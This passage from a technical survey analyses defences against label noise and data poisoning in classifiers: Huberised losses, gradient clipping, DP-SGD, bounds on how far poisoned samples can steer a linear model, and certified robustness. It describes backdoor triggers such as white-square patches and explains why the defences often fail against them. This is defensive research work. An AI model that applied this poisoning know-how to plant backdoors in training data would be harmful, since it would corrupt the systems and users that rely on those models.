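With 20% of the labels flipped, a large first weight gives the mislabelled samples at (1, 0) a high logistic loss, so the best first weight is only about 1.6. The second weight rises to about 3.2, because that improves the fit at (1/24, 5/24). The samples at (1/24, −1/24) then have a margin of (1.6 − 3.2)/24, which is negative, so the model misclassifies half of the data. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated the experiment and got 50% accuracy at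 this noise level with both the logistic and the Huberised loss.

Menon and colleagues' alternative is partially Huberised cross-entropy, which classified the clean test samples perfectly in the same experiment. For a threshold τ above 1, it is

L = −log p, if p > 1/τ

L = 1 + log τ − τp, if p ≤ 1/τ

This loss caps the slope with respect to p at τ, whereas the slope for cross-entropy is 1/p. When p is below 1/τ, the label-logit gradient is therefore τp(1 − p), which goes to zero with p because the capped slope no longer cancels the factor p. Ordinary clipping caps the label-logit gradient of cross-entropy, 1 − p, which is already at most 1.

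The loss can't exceed 1 + log τ, which is 1.69 for τ = 2 and 3.30 for τ = 10. The sample weight is 1 above the threshold and τp below it, so the patched horse at p = 0.006 keeps 1.3% of its cross-entropy gradient at τ = 2 and 6% at τ = 10. Menon and colleagues prove that, under uniformly random label errors, the classifier that is best on clean data comes within a fixed distance of the lowest possible loss on noisy data. Like the symmetry theorem, this result does not cover a patch that always comes with the label "dog".

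The results with deep networks are less clear-cut. Both teams trained a ResNet-50 on photographs, with 60% of the labels randomly corrupted and the batch gradient clipped to a maximum length of 0.1. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, replication | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.6 | 44.0 | 11.4 | 26.7 |
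| Cross-entropy with clipping | 44.2 | 67.6 | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| Partially Huberised (τ = 2 on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100) | 72.2 | 73.2 | 18.5 | 24.3 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 60.0 | 53.3 | 29.9 | 40.3 |

In the replication, clipping raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and halved it on CIFAR-100. Slower learning would explain both results. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient length of at most 0.1, each step is very short, which can keep a network from memorising wrong labels and from learning a hundred classes. On CIFAR-100 without any wrong labels, clipping reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 23.5%.

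The new loss's performance also depends heavily on its threshold, τ. At τ = 10, it did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 at every noise level in the replication. Mizrahi and colleagues found that at τ = 50 it matched cross-entropy on clean labels and at 60% noise, and beat it by three to four points at the noise levels in between.

### Are poisoned gradients larger?

The case for clipping as a defence against deliberate poisoning depends on poisoned samples having unusually large gradients. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured this on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In one test they overlaid coats on 100 pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". In another they built a backdoor by adding a white square to 1% of the training images and changing their labels to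 "coat". The square ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14 pixels.

They found that poisoned gradients were larger than clean ones and pointed in a different direction, and that both differences grew with the strength of the poison. But two of their three scenarios start from a network already trained on clean data. Clean samples have small gradients by then, so even an ordinary labelling mistake would produce an unusually large gradient.

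The method of measurement may exaggerate the difference too. Hong and colleagues average the gradients of each group over an epoch before comparing them. Their comparison of directions seems to require averaging the vectors, and gradients that point in different directions have a shorter average. A hundred clean gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions would have an average of length about 0.1, while a hundred aligned poisoned gradients of length 1 would have an average of length 1. Per-sample clipping would not reduce this tenfold difference, because the individual gradients are all the same length.

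### Clipping with noise

Hong and colleagues use the term "gradient shaping" for any defence that limits the size of gradients and reduces their differences in direction. They test it with an existing method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which clips each sample's gradient and adds random noise. DP-SGD is meant to keep a trained model from revealing whether any one person's data was in the training set.

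Hong and colleagues tried three attacks on models ranging from linear regression to convolutional networks. Against random label flipping, DP-SGD halved the drop in performance. It also prevented a clean-label attack from changing the answer on one chosen image with a single poisoned sample. The attack still worked when the attacker could add more samples, but it needed more of them than it did without DP-SGD. DP-SGD barely weakened a stronger attack on overall accuracy, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic. These results are consistent with clipping, which limits each sample's influence but still allows a group of samples to have a large combined effect.

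None of the three attacks was a backdoor. The closest evidence on backdoors is the *MM-BD* experiment described earlier, in which the attack still succeeded 88% of the time after training with clipping and noise.

The noise is unlikely to help much against a trigger. Suppose each batch contains five poisoned samples whose clipped gradients all point the same way and total 5C, and the noise has a standard deviation of C in that direction. After 100 steps, the poisoned gradients add up to 500C, but the noise typically adds up to only 10C because its sign changes at random.

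*Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (Oprea and Jagielski, 2021) examines whether the protection comes from privacy or from clipping. The attacker picks a test image and replaces five training samples with mislabelled copies of it. The baseline is the loss on that image in an undefended model trained on clean data. A defence's score is the defended model's rise above this baseline divided by the undefended model's rise, when both are trained on the poisoned data. A score of 0 means full protection, and 1 means none.

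One experiment provided privacy without clipping by training logistic regression with objective perturbation, which adds noise to the function that training minimises. On handwritten threes and fives, the median score was 9 at the weakest privacy setting and 27 at the strongest, so the private models did far worse than undefended ones. Clean accuracy fell from 100% to between 97.2% and 91.4%. However, the score overstates the poison's effect because it includes any rise in loss that the noise would have caused without an attack.

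Clipping without noise did better:

| Clipping limit | Clean accuracy | Median score | Targets better protected than without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 1 | – |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 | under 25% |

At the best setting, clipping helped with 60% of the targets, but for a quarter of the targets the attack did at least twice as much damage as without a defence. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that earlier successes of private training probably came from clipping. Their data support this only weakly, because clipping helped about as often as it hurt and they did not test the kind of noise that DP-SGD adds.

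The experiment is also relevant to the theory of Menon and colleagues. Oprea and Jagielski scaled every image to length 1, so each sample's gradient has length 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the sample's label, and clipping the gradient is the same as using a Huberised loss. A limit of 0.05 clips every sample with p below 0.95. Each of the five mislabelled copies then has a gradient of the same length as nearly every clean image's, however wrong its label is.

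### How far a poisoned sample can steer a linear model

Bounding the loss more reliably restricts attacks that try to make training end at particular parameters w, which Lu, Kamath and Yu analysed in 2023. Training can settle at w only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned samples cancel there, so their inner products with w must cancel too. If the training steps are small, a sample with a positive inner product makes w shorter and a sample with a negative one makes it longer.

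In a linear model with two classes, the inner product for one sample depends only on its margin m. For logistic loss it is

−m(1 − p) = −m / (1 + eᵐ)

The inner product is lowest where the derivative of m/(1 + eᵐ) is zero. This happens when eᵐ(m − 1) = 1, which gives m = 1.2785. There 1 + eᵐ equals m/(m − 1), so the fraction equals m − 1 and the inner product is −0.2785. The inner product has no upper limit, because it is close to −m when the margin m is very negative.

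The bounded loss 1 − p, called the sigmoid loss in this setting, has the inner product

−m p(1 − p)

Its extremes occur where m(2p − 1) = 1, at m = ±1.543, so the inner product always stays between −0.224 and 0.224.

| Margin of the poisoned sample | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 100 | 0.000 |
| −10 | 10.0 | 0.0005 |
| −1.54 | 1.27 | 0.224 |
| 1.28 | −0.2785 | −0.218 |
| 10 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

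The two losses differ most when the attacker wants to weaken a good classifier. Suppose the target w still gives each of 10,000 clean samples a margin of 1.28. Under logistic loss, the inner products of the clean samples' gradients with w add up to −2,785. If the attacker can choose features of any size, one poisoned sample with a margin of −2,785 cancels them. Under the sigmoid loss, the attacker would need about 9,700 poisoned samples.

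Menon and colleagues ran a similar test with one parameter, 10,000 ordinary samples near 1 and −1, and 50 mislabelled outliers near 200 and −200. The outliers make up only 0.5% of the data, but they are 200 times as far from zero, so they can offset the ordinary samples. The outliers moved the best parameter to zero under the logistic and Huberised losses, leaving the model unable to tell the classes apart, but had almost no effect under the partially Huberised loss.

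If the attacker wants a classifier that gets clean samples wrong, the comparison reverses. Suppose the target gives every clean sample a margin of −1. Under logistic loss, each clean sample contributes 0.731 and a poisoned one can offset at most 0.2785, so the attacker needs 2.6 poisoned samples for every clean one. Under the sigmoid loss, 0.88 are enough, because the bounded loss also reduces the contribution of each misclassified clean sample, to 0.197. Training with the sigmoid loss may not end at this target, though, because the loss is not convex and may have better solutions elsewhere. Logistic loss is convex, so any point where the gradients cancel is a minimum.

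None of these limits prevents a backdoor, because they apply only to the part of the gradient that points along w. A poisoned sample with features perpendicular to w has a margin of 0, and its gradient has no component along w under either loss. That gradient can still turn w, because it is half as long as the feature vector under logistic loss and a quarter as long under the sigmoid loss. A patch that never appears in clean images provides a direction perpendicular to w.

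Weight decay does limit w in every direction. With a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared length of w, the inner products imply that the squared length is at most 0.2785/λ under logistic loss and 0.224/λ under sigmoid loss, whatever data the attacker adds. For λ = 0.0005, the maximum length of w is 23.6 with logistic loss and 21.2 with sigmoid loss, so bounding the loss lowers the limit by only a tenth.

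Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, tries to weaken the trigger more directly by penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the image. For linear regression, this is equivalent to a stronger penalty on the weights. In deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gradient penalty lowered the attack success rate but always reduced test accuracy too. When it was combined with random cropping and flipping of the training images, the attacker had to poison a much larger share of the data. Training for longer recovered some accuracy but also made the poison more effective.

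### How much protection can anyone guarantee?

An attacker who controls only data is weaker than one who can send arbitrary gradients. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves this for training spread over n computers, f of which are compromised, where a central server combines the gradients with a rule that discards outliers. The paper examines how much the trained model's loss on any input could change if one honest sample changed, since a model that is very sensitive to single samples may generalise badly.

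For convex losses, poisoned data add an amount proportional to f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. Arbitrary gradients can add at least an amount proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)), a bound proved for f of at least n/3. With 40 bad computers out of 100, the two expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, before constant factors. They differ because a poisoned computer must compute real gradients of a smooth loss on data chosen in advance. In the proof for arbitrary gradients, the attacker watches the honest computers and sends a huge value as soon as one sample changes. However, the result concerns the gap between training and test loss, which a backdoor can leave unchanged on clean inputs.

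A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a model's behaviour by more than a stated amount. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute one by tracking an interval for every parameter. At each training step they widen the intervals to include every update the attacker could cause, and after training they bound the backdoor's success over all parameter values in the final intervals. If the attacker can add arbitrary samples, this works only with per-sample clipping, because a single unclipped sample could move the parameters any distance.

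The intervals can grow too wide to be useful. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 samples in each batch are poisoned, the clipping limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The poisoned samples can move the parameters by up to 0.005 per step, or 50 over 10,000 steps, which is more than twice the greatest length that weight decay allowed in the linear example. This excludes the further drift caused by shifted parameters changing the clean gradients. Sosnin and colleagues also note that their bounds are loose because they assume the worst set of poisoned samples for each parameter separately.

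Differential privacy gives a certificate that is easier to calculate. With privacy parameter ε, changing one training sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and changing k samples multiplies it by at most e^(kε). *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this property to show that private models resist a few poisoned samples but lose their protection as the number grows.

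The accuracies that Oprea and Jagielski measured on threes and fives show how quickly the guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned samples grows. With k poisoned samples, the error rate is at most e^(kε) times its clean value, and accuracy is at least e^(−kε) times its clean value. The table gives the stronger of these two guarantees.

| ε | Accuracy without poison | Guaranteed with 1 poisoned sample | With 2 | With 3 | With 5 |
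|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 86% | 77% | 61% | 8% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 86% | 62% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 79% | 2% | 0.2% | below 0.01% |

Actual attacks may do much less damage than the guarantee allows. But with three poisoned samples, the guarantee is already worse than a coin flip in two of the three settings. Keeping the factor e^(kε) below 2 for the 250 documents in the attack by Souly and colleagues would require an ε under 0.003.

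Some predictions of linear classifiers are fragile whatever the loss. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) count the fewest training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the attacker's answer on a chosen input. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels was enough for such a classifier to read one "0" as a "4". Training with a particular loss might not select that classifier, but no guarantee covering every classifier consistent with the labels can hold against two changes.

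Voting can produce larger guarantees. The defender trains many models, each on a small random sample of the data, and takes the majority answer. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines this with random noise on the features, labels and test input. Its certificates can therefore limit the number of poisoned samples, the changes to their features and labels, and the change a trigger makes at test time, all together.

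In a simple version without noise, suppose each model trains on 1,000 random draws from the 50,000 photographs, and 90% of the models answer "horse" and 5% "dog". Poisoned images can affect only the models that drew at least one of them. The majority answer cannot change if fewer than 42.5% of the models are affected, which holds for up to 27 poisoned images. With 100 draws per model, the limit rises to 275 images, but models trained on so few photographs are unlikely to agree as often. With the 2,500 patched images of the running example, almost every set of 1,000 draws contains some poison, so the method guarantees nothing.
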